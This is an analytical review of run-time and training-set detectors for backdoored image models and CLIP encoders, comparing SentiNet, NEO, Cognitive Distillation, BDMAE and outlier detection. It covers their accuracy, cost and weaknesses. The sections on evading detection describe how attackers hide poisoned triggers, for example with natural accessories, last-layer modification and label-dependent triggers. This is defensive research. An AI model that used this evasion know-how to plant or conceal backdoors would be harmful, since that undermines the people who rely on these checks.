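The ResNet-50 results mostly support Cognitive Distillation. Masks were still small for filters, warps and blended pictures, at poisoning rates 10 to 100 times lower than the lowest in its original evaluation. Full-image triggers can therefore have small minimal patterns in models other than ordinary classifiers.

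The exception is the patch with unchanged captions, where the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas. The detector did no better than guessing on this attack, even though the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that captions written from a few templates give the model one strong signal to learn, much like a class label, and that the lack of such a signal in varied captions might interfere with the mask search.

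Cognitive Distillation was unreliable on the transformer. Some low scores may matter little, because several attacks rarely worked on that model. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) includes a useful check for such cases. In a test of its own detector against one attack, the trigger worked on 90% of the poisoned pictures the detector caught but on only 49% of those it missed.

A weak trigger can't explain the patch's AUROC of 8.40%, because the patch worked 99.8% of the time. An AUROC that low means that the poisoned picture had the larger mask in about 92% of comparisons with a clean one. Reversing the score would have made a good detector for this model, but a defender couldn't know that without examples of the trigger, and the same reversal would ruin detection for Blend. The study's main discussion doesn't explain the result.

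A defender who only needs to clean a training set can avoid the weaker encoder. Huang and colleagues recommend training a ResNet-50 encoder to find suspicious pictures, then training any other encoder on the remaining pictures. This doesn't help someone who has to check inputs to a transformer that is already in use.

### How outlier detection beat the mask search

The outlier detectors in the CLIP study don't search the picture at all. They compare its representation with those of other pictures in a random batch. For a picture $q$, let $d_k(q)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. One of the simpler scores is

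$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A score well above 1 means the picture is more isolated than its neighbours. DAO refines this score by adjusting each ratio for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

The low poisoning rates help the method. The model puts pictures with the trigger in their own region, far from the clean ones. In a batch of 1,024 pictures with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned picture has about a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one, in which case its nearest neighbours are all clean and far away. At higher rates it is more likely to have poisoned neighbours close by, although Huang and colleagues report that outlier detection still worked with 10% of the data poisoned.

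Outlier detection took 15 minutes for the whole collection, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation on the same hardware. It needs one representation per picture, while Cognitive Distillation has to optimise a separate mask for each. Cognitive Distillation's slowness would be a serious disadvantage on web-scale data even if the two methods were equally accurate. But outlier detection doesn't produce a mask, so an investigator who wants to see the trigger still needs another method.

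DAO's own scores also fell when another group tested it. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report an average AUROC of 92.94% over nine attacks, with a ResNet-50 encoder and 0.5% of the data poisoned. The earlier study averaged 99.42% with the same type of encoder. However, the models were quite different, with the newer ones classifying about 59% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 17% in the earlier study.

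Two of the newer results are also internally inconsistent. For Blend, Chen and colleagues report that DAO detects every poisoned image at a false positive rate of 3.33%. That requires an AUROC of at least 96.67%, but they list 84.50%. The BadNets figures conflict in the same way. If the false positive rates are right, DAO's average AUROC was at least 94.6%, so the drop was smaller than it appears.

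### Recent comparisons that leave both methods out

Several newer studies that compare detectors leave out both NEO and Cognitive Distillation. Chen and colleagues retested DAO but not the mask search it had outperformed. *IBD-PSC* (2024) compares its method with STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP, three detectors that alter the input. *BackdoorIDS* compares its method with the patch-processing method of Doan and colleagues and with DeDe, which reconstructs pictures from fragments.

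The largest of these comparisons is in *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 existing detectors on training sets with unequal class sizes. In one test, on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, nine of the ten classes were made smaller than the remaining one. When the largest class went from 2 to 100 times the size of the smallest, STRIP's TPR fell from 90.2% to 49.5%. The TPR of MSPC, which fits one mask to the whole training set, fell from 88.2% to 23.4%. These results raise the question of how well Cognitive Distillation works when class sizes are unequal, which its own evaluations don't address.

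Lin and colleagues attribute such drops largely to statistics computed across the dataset, which the biggest classes dominate. Cognitive Distillation may be less affected because it fits a separate mask to each image. But mask sizes may differ between common and rare classes. If rare classes had smaller masks, a single threshold would flag their clean images most often, and filtering would remove examples from the classes that already have the fewest.

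## Can an attacker who knows about the search defeat it?

An attacker who knows about NEO can defeat it with a trigger that no small square can cover, such as a warp or a faint overlay. Cognitive Distillation is harder to evade. Huang and colleagues argue that evading it makes an attack either easier to notice or less likely to succeed, but later attacks have weakened it while staying inconspicuous and succeeding most of the time.

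### NEO's own tests

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO against four attacks that the Neural Cleanse researchers had used to test their own defence. They trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models for each attack and ran NEO on 100 poisoned images per model.

| Attack | ASR, MNIST | Detected, MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers for one label | 98.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 96% |
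| Two triggers for two labels | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 88% |
| Trigger for one source class (modified NEO) | 98.7% | 100% | 92.1% | 91% |
| Trigger with 50% transparency | 99.1% | 100% | 94.5% | 86% |

In the first two attacks, one trigger was a square and the other was a group of three small squares. NEO can be used without knowing how many triggers a model has, because it searches for any region that changes the label when covered. But each test picture probably carried only one trigger, so the 96% doesn't show that NEO can handle redundant triggers in the same picture.

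The CIFAR-10 results are also too imprecise to rank the attacks with confidence. With 100 pictures, a measured rate of 86% is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 91%. Some misses were probably harmless, since the half-transparent trigger failed to force the attacker's label about 5% of the time anyway. Udeshi and colleagues report no false positive rates for these tests.

NEO's original version missed the source-specific attack, in which the trigger was meant to work only on cars in CIFAR-10 and on the digit 1 in MNIST. Covering the trigger on a car does change the label, so the search itself works. The problem is the confirmation step, which pastes the covered patch onto clean pictures. If these come equally from all ten classes, only a tenth of them show cars. The CIFAR-10 trigger worked on about 92% of cars and 47% of other pictures, so it would change the labels of about

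$$0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.9 \times 0.47 \approx 52\%$$

of the check pictures. On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 21%, far below the 90% threshold that NEO used for digits in its main tests. NEO would therefore dismiss the trigger as an ordinary patch.

The solution was to take the check pictures from the class the model predicts once the trigger is covered. If the model labels the covered picture "car", NEO pastes the patch onto other cars, where the trigger works about 92% of the time. The defender doesn't have to suspect a source-specific attack or guess its source class. But the model has to classify the covered picture correctly. If the blocker causes the model to mistake the car for a truck, NEO will test the patch on trucks and may still dismiss it.

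### What NEO can't do without

NEO assumes that a small square can cover the trigger, that the trigger stays in one position, and that it works on other pictures. A defender could drop the assumption about position by searching every picture from scratch, though this would be much slower.

The defender could also skip the confirmation step, which assumes that the trigger works on other pictures. NEO could then flag a small trigger made for a single picture, but it would raise more false alarms, especially on faces.

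NEO works only if the trigger is confined to a region it can cover. A much larger blocker wouldn't help against a warp or an overlay, because it would hide the object as well as the trigger.

An attacker loses little effectiveness by using a full-image trigger instead. In the Cognitive Distillation experiments, the WaNet warp succeeded at least 96% of the time on all five CIFAR-10 networks. All four attacks in NEO's own tests used triggers that a square could cover, so those tests didn't include full-image triggers. Udeshi and colleagues also say that NEO doesn't cover other domains such as speech recognition, and *STEP* (2026) reports that NEO did no better than chance against seven backdoor attacks on an audio model.

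### Cognitive Distillation's own tests

Huang and colleagues tested three ways of evading their detector, all with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The first was to make the trigger more prominent, by enlarging the BadNets patch or making the Blend overlay more visible. Both changes made detection worse, but the trigger escaped detection only when it was about as large as the picture's main object. The drop in detection is a little surprising if networks ignore most of a large trigger. It may happen because the mask has to reproduce the strength of the model's output as well as its label. If each additional part of a prominent trigger raises the score for the attacker's class, the mask has to keep more of the trigger.

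The second was to weaken the trigger, either by poisoning fewer training pictures or by making the Blend overlay fainter. Cognitive Distillation withstood lower poisoning rates better than the other detectors. It was less robust when the overlay's visibility fell below 2%, but the attack was also losing its effect at that point.

The third assumed a stronger attacker, who controls the training as well as the data. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the model to be equally sensitive to every pixel of a poisoned image, hoping to enlarge the masks.

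| Triggers | Result of the modified training |
|---|---|
| BadNets, CL, Trojan, Dynamic, Blend | AUROC stayed above 0.8 |
| DFST, Nashville, Smooth (all style triggers) | Masks grew, but ASR fell to 40% or less |
| FC, SIG, WaNet | ASR was low, but the detector still found poisoned pictures |

The attack success rate stayed at 100% for BadNets but fell to 15.6% for the Nashville filter. Huang and colleagues conclude from the three tests that an attacker has to sacrifice stealth or success to evade the detector, and even then evades it only partially.

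### How strong that evidence is

Without the penalty, all five attacks in the first row had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ResNet-18, so an AUROC just above 0.8 would be a large drop. If mask norms followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.8 would mean that a threshold flagging 16% of clean pictures caught only about 58% of poisoned ones. The actual scores may be well above 0.8, but the bound alone doesn't show that the detector remains useful. If the AUROC did fall that far for BadNets, the attack would partly evade detection with no loss of success and no change to the trigger.

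The penalty is also an indirect way to attack the search. It controls the model's gradients, while Cognitive Distillation measures the model's output when most of the picture is removed. A model can be equally sensitive to tiny changes everywhere and still need only a small region to produce its label. The penalty's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker who targets the mask size directly would fail. Huang and colleagues also report only one strength of the penalty, so a weaker one might have enlarged the masks for style triggers while reducing attack success less.

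The choice of network matters even more. Cognitive Distillation worked best on ResNet-18, but on PreActResNet-101 even an ordinary BadNets attack partly evaded the detector without becoming less successful. The trade-off between evasion and attack success that Huang and colleagues describe therefore doesn't hold for every network.

### Whether lost success is a real cost

An attack that works 15.6% of the time may still be useful to someone who can try repeatedly. If ten attempts with different pictures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 82%. But a face-recognition lock might block further attempts after a few failures, and an attacker trying to make a car misread a particular stop sign may get only one chance.

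*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes attackers who deliberately lower their attack success rate (ASR). STRIP clearly separated poisoned inputs from clean ones when the ASR was high, but the two overlapped when it was low, because the weaker triggers stopped controlling the prediction once STRIP altered the input. This result concerns STRIP and may not carry over to mask size, but it shows that an attacker can have reason to accept a lower ASR.

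The tests by Huang and colleagues don't show whether the successful attacks escaped detection. When the Nashville trigger works on only 15.6% of pictures, most of the pictures carrying it still get their ordinary label and should have ordinary masks. These pictures could account for much of the apparent evasion. A more informative test would measure the detection rate only among pictures where the trigger changed the label. If those still had small masks, the attacker would have made the trigger less effective without making it much harder to detect.

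### Large triggers that don't look suspicious

A large trigger makes an attack easier to notice only if it looks out of place. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses everyday accessories, including sunglasses, a fake beard and a face mask, as triggers for a face-recognition model. The attacker adds faint noise to some training pictures of the target person, none of which show the accessory, and leaves their labels correct. Later, another person chosen by the attacker puts on the accessory, and the model mistakes them for the target.

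In the test of run-time detectors, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time.

| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| STRIP | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Frequency detector | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Cognitive Distillation was the only method to catch any poisoned pictures, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of clean ones. If 1% of incoming pictures carried the trigger, only about 1.2% of flagged pictures would be poisoned, barely more than the 1% base rate. A different threshold would reduce the false alarms, but these rates suggest that the masks of clean and poisoned pictures overlap heavily.

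Dao and colleagues attribute the failures to how the model learns the backdoor. Ordinary digital attacks make a network memorise a pattern, while this attack teaches it features of a particular person wearing the accessory. The backdoor may therefore depend on parts of the face as well as the accessory, which would enlarge the mask. A drawback of the attack is that similar objects or other people wearing the accessory sometimes activate the backdoor by accident.

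### An invisible trigger with ordinary masks

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an even clearer exception to the claimed trade-off. The attacker takes a clean model, changes only its last layer, and adds nearly invisible noise to each picture at attack time. With ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four datasets. The mask norms of clean and poisoned pictures covered similar ranges. On CIFAR-10 the poisoned pictures had the larger masks, so a detector looking for small masks would flag clean pictures instead.

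This result is plausible because the layers that extract features come from clean training and never learned a simple trigger. Instead, the noise pushes the picture's deep features towards a region that the altered last layer assigns to the attacker's label. The noise probably has to act across much of the picture to do this, and a mask that removed most of the noise would change the output.

The attack is outside the threat model of Huang and colleagues, who assume that the attacker can poison the data but not alter the model. It is also close to an ordinary adversarial example, because the attacker has to optimise the noise for each picture and the altered layer mainly reduces how much noise is needed. On CIFAR-10, aiming directly at the target class's features took noise more than twice as strong (an $L_2$ norm of 2.90 against 1.28). The attack remains stealthy and successful, but the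 attacker needs access to the model and more computation for every picture. Zhang and colleagues show the distributions of mask norms without giving detection rates, so it is uncertain how often the attack evades detection.

### Labels that depend on the trigger and the object

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested Cognitive Distillation against attacks with several target labels. In one set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a single trigger moved pictures from five classes to five different labels, so the model has to recognise both the original object and the trigger to choose the label. The table compares these attacks with versions that use the same kind of trigger to force one label.

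| Trigger | One label: ASR | One label: TPR / FPR | Five labels: ASR | Five labels: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.8% | 78.0% / 43.9% | 80.3% | 47.4% / 31.6% |
| Blended overlay | 99.8% | 85.1% / 49.6% | 91.6% | 74.7% / 55.9% |
| Faint, smooth pattern (LF) | 99.1% | 88.4% / 24.3% | 93.8% | 62.0% / 41.6% |
| Hidden pattern, different in each picture (SSBA) | 97.1% | 91.3% / 3.8% | 92.4% | 72.6% / 25.2% |

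For all four triggers, the gap between the true and false positive rates shrank by at least 16 percentage points. The ASR fell by only 5 to 14 points, and the attacker didn't need a more visible trigger. But the attacker can no longer send every picture to the same label, which matters if, for example, they want every sign classified as a speed limit sign.

Cognitive Distillation did poorly in this study even against the simple BadNets attack, where it flagged 43.9% of clean pictures, so its settings may not have suited the network. The comparison between one and five labels is more informative than either result alone, because both used the same type of network and the same dataset.

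A source-specific attack called TaCT made less difference on CIFAR-10, where the true positive rate was 80.5% and the false positive rate was 53.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, the detector flagged more than 99% of both clean and poisoned images, which made it useless.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Adap-Blend, an attack meant to stop poisoned pictures from standing out in the model's deep features. On CIFAR-10, Cognitive Distillation flagged no pictures, clean or poisoned, which suggests that the threshold was below every mask norm. The detector caught some pictures poisoned by this attack in the PSBD study, so the threshold may explain the complete failure. On Tiny ImageNet, where the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, the detector caught 73.7% of poisoned pictures but also flagged 39.7% of clean ones.

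### What Cognitive Distillation can't do without

Cognitive Distillation works only if the model relies on less of a poisoned picture than of a clean one to produce its output, but the trigger doesn't have to be compact. A defender can adjust the threshold or the penalty on each pixel, but neither change helps if the model relies on similar amounts of both kinds of picture.

An attack that makes the label depend on both the trigger and the object challenges this assumption, because the mask has to keep part of each. NEO could still detect the patch version, since covering the patch would reveal the original object and the same patch would work on other pictures of that class. NEO would not have this advantage against the faint overlay, which has no patch for its square to cover.

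## How do these searches compare with SentiNet in cost, accuracy and reach?

In the two tests that allow a rough comparison, SentiNet catches small patch triggers at least as well as NEO. However, it needs the model's gradients and can't handle full-image triggers. Cognitive Distillation covers more kinds of trigger, while BDMAE needs the least access and no clean pictures from the defender's task. SentiNet, Cognitive Distillation and BDMAE run the classifier dozens or hundreds of times for each picture. NEO does too until it finds a trigger, after which it needs only one extra run for most pictures.

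### How SentiNet works

Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to detect any small object that forces the same label on almost every picture containing it. Such objects include backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, which are patterns that fool a model with no backdoor.

SentiNet starts with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label and keeps every part above 15% of the heatmap's maximum. This region may include ordinary content, such as a face next to the trigger, so SentiNet tries to trim it. It cuts the image into segments, runs the model on each one, and takes the two most confident labels other than the predicted one. It then subtracts each label's heatmap region from the original region separately. For example, if a photograph of one actor carries a trigger that makes the model name another, some segments should still produce the right name, and subtracting that name's region removes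 the face. SentiNet also tests the untrimmed region, so it has up to three candidates.

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many then receive the suspicious label. A large region can pass this test without containing a trigger, because it covers most of the clean picture and adds an object of its own. SentiNet therefore also fills the same area with an inert pattern, usually random noise, and records the model's average confidence. If the confidence stays high, the region is too small to hide much, so any change of label must come from what the region contains. The invented numbers below show how the two measurements work together.

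| Region | Pictures that get the suspicious label | Average confidence with noise instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 95 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Small piece of a clean picture | 4 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Large piece of a clean picture | 70 of 100 | 0.35 |

Only the trigger scores high on both measurements. SentiNet plots them for a set of clean pictures, fits a curve along the upper edge of the points, and flags a new picture if its point lies well beyond the curve. The defender needs no examples of attacks.

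NEO and SentiNet both transplant suspicious pixels onto clean pictures and differ mainly in how they find the region. NEO covers random squares until the label changes, while SentiNet takes the region from a heatmap. The heatmap also sets the region's size, so the defender doesn't have to guess how large the trigger is.

This difference matters when a picture carries two redundant triggers, which NEO misses. SentiNet doesn't need the label to change, and either trigger is enough to hijack other pictures. When Chou and colleagues put two adversarial patches in each picture, the heatmap found both 97.4% of the time.

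SentiNet probably shares the original NEO's weakness against source-specific triggers, because its test pictures also come from many classes. SentiNet could use NEO's solution by taking its test pictures from the classes that its segments suggest, but Chou and colleagues didn't try this.

Cognitive Distillation evaluates a picture only by the size of its mask. It doesn't transplant a small pattern into other pictures to see whether the pattern changes their classification, a check that would help rule out some false alarms. But it can detect a trigger made for a single picture, which Chou and colleagues list as a challenge for SentiNet.

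### SentiNet's original results

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models and on an ImageNet classifier with no backdoor.

| Model | Attack | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | TrojanNN trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | BadNets flower | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet classifier | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet classifier | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
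| ImageNet classifier | Printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

For these results, the reported average TPR is 96.22% and the average FPR is 4.64%. These averages include the face model twice, once for each of two inert patterns, and leave out the printed patch. For the two backdoored models alone, the average TPR is about 92% and the average FPR is about 7%.

If 1% of incoming pictures carried a trigger, about 77% of SentiNet's alarms on faces would be real, but only 6% of those on traffic signs. The figure for faces is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm among 400 clean pictures.

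Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on signs to the heatmap. It had only 12 by 12 cells for that network, so the regions probably included content unrelated to the trigger.

The way SentiNet counts hijacked pictures may also have contributed. The published pseudocode counts every test picture that has the suspicious label after the transplant, including those that had it before. The 100 test signs came evenly from all classes, so with three classes about 33 would count as hijacked before SentiNet pasted anything. On a face model with thousands of names, hardly any test pictures would already have the suspicious label.

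### SentiNet and NEO on the same models

NEO can be roughly compared with SentiNet because Udeshi and colleagues tested it on the same backdoored face model and also used traffic-sign models from Gu and colleagues. NEO's true positive rate was 86% on faces and 76% on signs, which looks clearly worse than SentiNet's 99.2% and 85.0%.

Part of the gap comes from which pictures the two teams counted. Chou and colleagues left out pictures on which the trigger failed to force the attacker's label, while Udeshi and colleagues included every picture with a trigger. On faces, the trigger changed 45 of the 50 labels in NEO's test, and NEO corrected at least 41 of those, or 91%. On signs, SentiNet caught 114 of the 134 successful attacks. If it flagged none of the 11 failed attacks, it caught 79% of all the signs with a trigger, close to NEO's 76%.

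SentiNet seems better on faces, while detection on signs may be about equal. NEO had a lower false alarm rate on signs, at 1.8% against SentiNet's 13.1%, but it usually checked only one known position per clean picture, whereas SentiNet analysed every picture from scratch.

### Large triggers and attacks on the heatmap

SentiNet works best on small triggers. As a patch grows, the inert pattern substituted for it hides more of each test picture and the model's confidence falls, so the trigger starts to look like a large piece of a clean picture. Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the picture could escape detection and still succeed 90% of the time. A warp or faint overlay that spans the whole picture would be even harder to detect, since a region containing the full trigger would replace the entire test picture.

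They also tried to build adversarial patches that fool the classifier while keeping the Grad-CAM heatmap away from the patch. They made 40 patches for each of several trade-offs between these goals and pasted each patch onto 100 pictures. At the best trade-off, only about 10% of the pictures met both goals. Making a patch less visible to Grad-CAM generally made it less effective at fooling the classifier.

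That is encouraging for adversarial patches, but a backdoor attacker may also control the model's training and could try to make its heatmaps highlight areas away from the trigger. This is a stronger attack than optimising a patch against a fixed model. Chou and colleagues considered an attacker who trains the model to react to the inert pattern, but the defender can avoid this by choosing the pattern after training.

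### Does searching find the trigger better than a heatmap?

Sun and colleagues' comparison of BDMAE with Februus is a closer test of heatmaps against searches. Februus finds the suspicious region with Grad-CAM, removes it, and fills the gap with a generative network. It relies on the same kind of heatmap as SentiNet but doesn't transplant the region.

They replaced Grad-CAM with two newer variants, XGradCAM and GradCAM++, to suit deeper networks. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence. Without a defence, the rate was at least 98% in every row.

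| Pictures and network | Februus, XGradCAM | Februus, GradCAM++ | BDMAE, Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.0% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 17.7% | 16.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, irregular coloured curves | 68.1% | 35.9% | 10.5% |

The heatmaps did better than the search on one face network and much worse on another, although the task was the same. BDMAE varied less because it uses only labels and doesn't depend on how gradients flow through a particular network. The heatmaps did worst on the irregular curves, which often consist of several fragments.

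Februus also damaged clean pictures more than BDMAE did. ResNet-50's accuracy on clean faces was 65.5% under Februus using XGradCAM, 91.3% under BDMAE and 95.5% with no defence.

The attack success rate depends heavily on where the defender cuts off the heatmap. For a trigger of one coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, raising XGradCAM's cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the rate from 7.8% to 33.0%. Sun and colleagues chose the best of three cut-offs for each attack, which gave Februus an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have. The two defences also fill gaps differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of finding the right region.

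SentiNet can only transplant a trigger that its heatmap has found, so it would have trouble with a model like the ResNet-50 that Subramanya and colleagues tested, where the heatmap usually missed the trigger.

### How often each method runs the classifier

The next table counts the work for one picture, using each method's published settings.

| Method | Runs of the classifier | Other work |
|---|---|---|
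| SentiNet | 200 per candidate region, up to 600 in total | Segmentation, a run on each segment, three heatmaps |
| NEO, before it finds a trigger | 400, plus the check set for each suspicious position | Finding the dominant colour |
| NEO, after it finds a trigger | 1, plus the check set if the label changes | Finding the dominant colour |
| Cognitive Distillation | 100 forward and 100 backward | None |
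| BDMAE | 47 | About 50 autoencoder runs |

By this count, the methods differ less in computation than their published running times suggest. Much of the difference in speed comes from how much of each method's work a graphics card can do at once. NEO's 400 placements are independent of each other, as are SentiNet's transplants, so the card can process them in large batches. Cognitive Distillation has to run its 100 steps in order, because each step adjusts the mask from the one before. A defender can process many pictures together, but still has to wait for all 100 steps to get a result for any of them.

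BDMAE falls in between, because its first 25 restorations are independent but each of its ten refinement rounds uses scores from the previous round. Sun and colleagues give no running time. On small pictures, the autoencoder probably accounts for most of the running time, because BDMAE enlarges even a 32-by-32 picture to 224 by 224 before restoring it.

Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds per picture on a VGG-16 network, with about 2 seconds for segmentation, 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 0.1 seconds for running the test pictures through the network. That last step actually took 2.5 seconds in their implementation, which would make the total 4.9 seconds, but they attributed the difference to software overhead. Their 0.1-second figure assumes that a whole batch takes no longer than a single picture, which is unlikely for hundreds of pictures on a network as large as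 VGG-16.

A neural network could segment the picture in as little as 0.02 seconds, removing most of the delay. Chou and colleagues decided against using one because an attacker can manipulate such networks to control the position and size of the segments. They consider SentiNet fast enough for face recognition but possibly too slow for autonomous driving.

### What NEO's 4.4 milliseconds means

Udeshi and colleagues report that NEO takes as little as 4.4 milliseconds per picture. This is the average for a stream of 500 handwritten digits that took 2.20 seconds in total and in which the first trigger came early. NEO runs its full search only until it finds a trigger, so the average depends heavily on how long that takes. The table shows their total times divided by 500 for streams in which the first poisoned picture came 10%, 50% or 80% of the way through.

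| Model | First trigger at 10% | First trigger at 50% | First trigger at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.0044 s | 0.18 s | 0.28 s |
| VGG Face | 5.5 s | 12.8 s | 20.0 s |
| Traffic signs | 13.7 s | 40.6 s | 66.1 s |

Even these averages understate the time a full search takes, because they include the quick checks NEO makes after it finds the first trigger. When the first trigger appeared at the 80% mark, NEO had to search about 400 pictures. Dividing the search time by 400 gives about 0.35 seconds per digit, 23 seconds per face and 82 seconds per traffic sign.

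The reported time of 2.20 seconds looks too low even for an early trigger. At 0.35 seconds each, searching the first 50 digits should take about 18 seconds. The reported time allows only about six searches, so NEO may have reached a poisoned digit sooner than the 10% label suggests.

A model with no backdoor has no trigger to find, so NEO would search every picture in full. At 82 seconds each, 10,000 traffic signs would take more than nine days. Udeshi and colleagues argue that long searches shouldn't matter much in practice, because an attacker who has planted a backdoor will want to use it soon. But the attacker could wait, and the defender would have to keep searching in the meantime.

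When all 500 pictures carried a trigger, the extra time NEO needed averaged 29%. This is close to the best case, since NEO can find the trigger in the first picture and then only has to check one position. On faces, the extra time was 69 seconds for the whole set, or about 0.14 seconds per picture.

A better implementation could make the full search much faster. The times above average about 0.06 seconds per placement on faces and 0.2 seconds on signs, which suggests that NEO ran the placements one at a time. Its pseudocode also recalculates the picture's dominant colour before each of the 400 placements, although the picture hasn't changed. A regular grid of placements would help too.

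### The cost of scanning a training set

Scanning a training set with Cognitive Distillation can take more passes through the model than training it did. Each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes, which is equivalent to 100 epochs of training. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for only 60 epochs.

A scan takes two and a half times as many passes as training on GTSRB, where training ran for 40 epochs, but half as many on the ImageNet subset, where it ran for 200. Each pass also takes somewhat less computation than in training, because the search needs gradients for the mask but not for the network's weights.

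Filtering CIFAR-10 means training twice and scanning once, which takes up to 220 epochs' worth of passes, compared with 60 for ordinary training. That is manageable for a small dataset, especially since the defender does it only once.

In the CLIP study, the method processed roughly 57 pictures per second in bulk. This rate can't be compared directly with SentiNet's 2.5 seconds, which is the time for one picture, because the hardware was handling many pictures at once.

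NEO and SentiNet are less suited to scanning training sets. Both need clean pictures for their transplants, and a defender with an untrusted dataset may not have any. SentiNet takes an estimated 2.5 seconds per picture, so scanning 50,000 pictures would take about 35 hours.

### Missing comparisons, and the option of repairing the model

None of the papers that introduced these four methods compares all of them on the same backdoored models. Udeshi and colleagues didn't compare NEO with SentiNet, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare Cognitive Distillation with either. Sun and colleagues argued that NEO's search wouldn't scale to complex triggers or large pictures, but they didn't run it. Any ranking of the four therefore depends on results from different models, triggers and thresholds.

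Some newer work doesn't search pictures at all. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small trainable block into the backdoored model and leaves the rest unchanged. It trains the block on clean pictures, using adversarial changes to them as stand-ins for the unknown trigger. The model first predicts a label for each new picture without the block, then runs again with the block, which uses that label to select which features to filter out.

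With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the best version reduced the attack success rate to an average of 0.46% across seven attacks, including a blended overlay and a WaNet warp. Accuracy on clean pictures was 91.84%, about one percentage point lower than without the defence. With only 50 clean pictures, the attack success rate rose to 3.46% and clean accuracy fell to 88.88%.

This defence needs only two runs per picture, so a defender with access to the model's gradients and some clean data may prefer it to SentiNet if the only goal is correct labels. It doesn't show which pictures carried a trigger or what the trigger looked like, so a search is still useful for investigating an attack or cleaning a training set. The main comparison by Zhu and colleagues covers nine other defences that alter the model or its training, but none that searches individual pictures.

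### The four methods side by side

The table summarises what each method needs and what a defender gets from it. "Runs" means runs of the classifier for one picture.

| | SentiNet | NEO | Cognitive Distillation | BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients and internal features | Labels only | Gradients, plus logits or deep features | Labels only |
| Clean pictures needed | Yes, 100 for the transplants | Yes, for the check set and threshold | At run time, to set the threshold; optional for training sets | None, but it needs a pretrained autoencoder |
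| Runs | 200 to 600, plus segments and heatmaps | 400 until the first find, then at least 1 | 100 forward and 100 backward | 47, plus about 50 autoencoder runs |
| Patch triggers | Yes, if small | Yes, if small and in a fixed position | Usually, but it depends on the network | Yes |
| Full-image triggers | No | No | Often | Rarely |
| Gives a location | Yes, but coarse | Yes | Yes for patches; uncertain for full-image triggers | Yes, to the nearest patch of its grid |
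| Repairs the label | Suggested but not tested | Yes | No | Yes, with some loss of accuracy on clean pictures |
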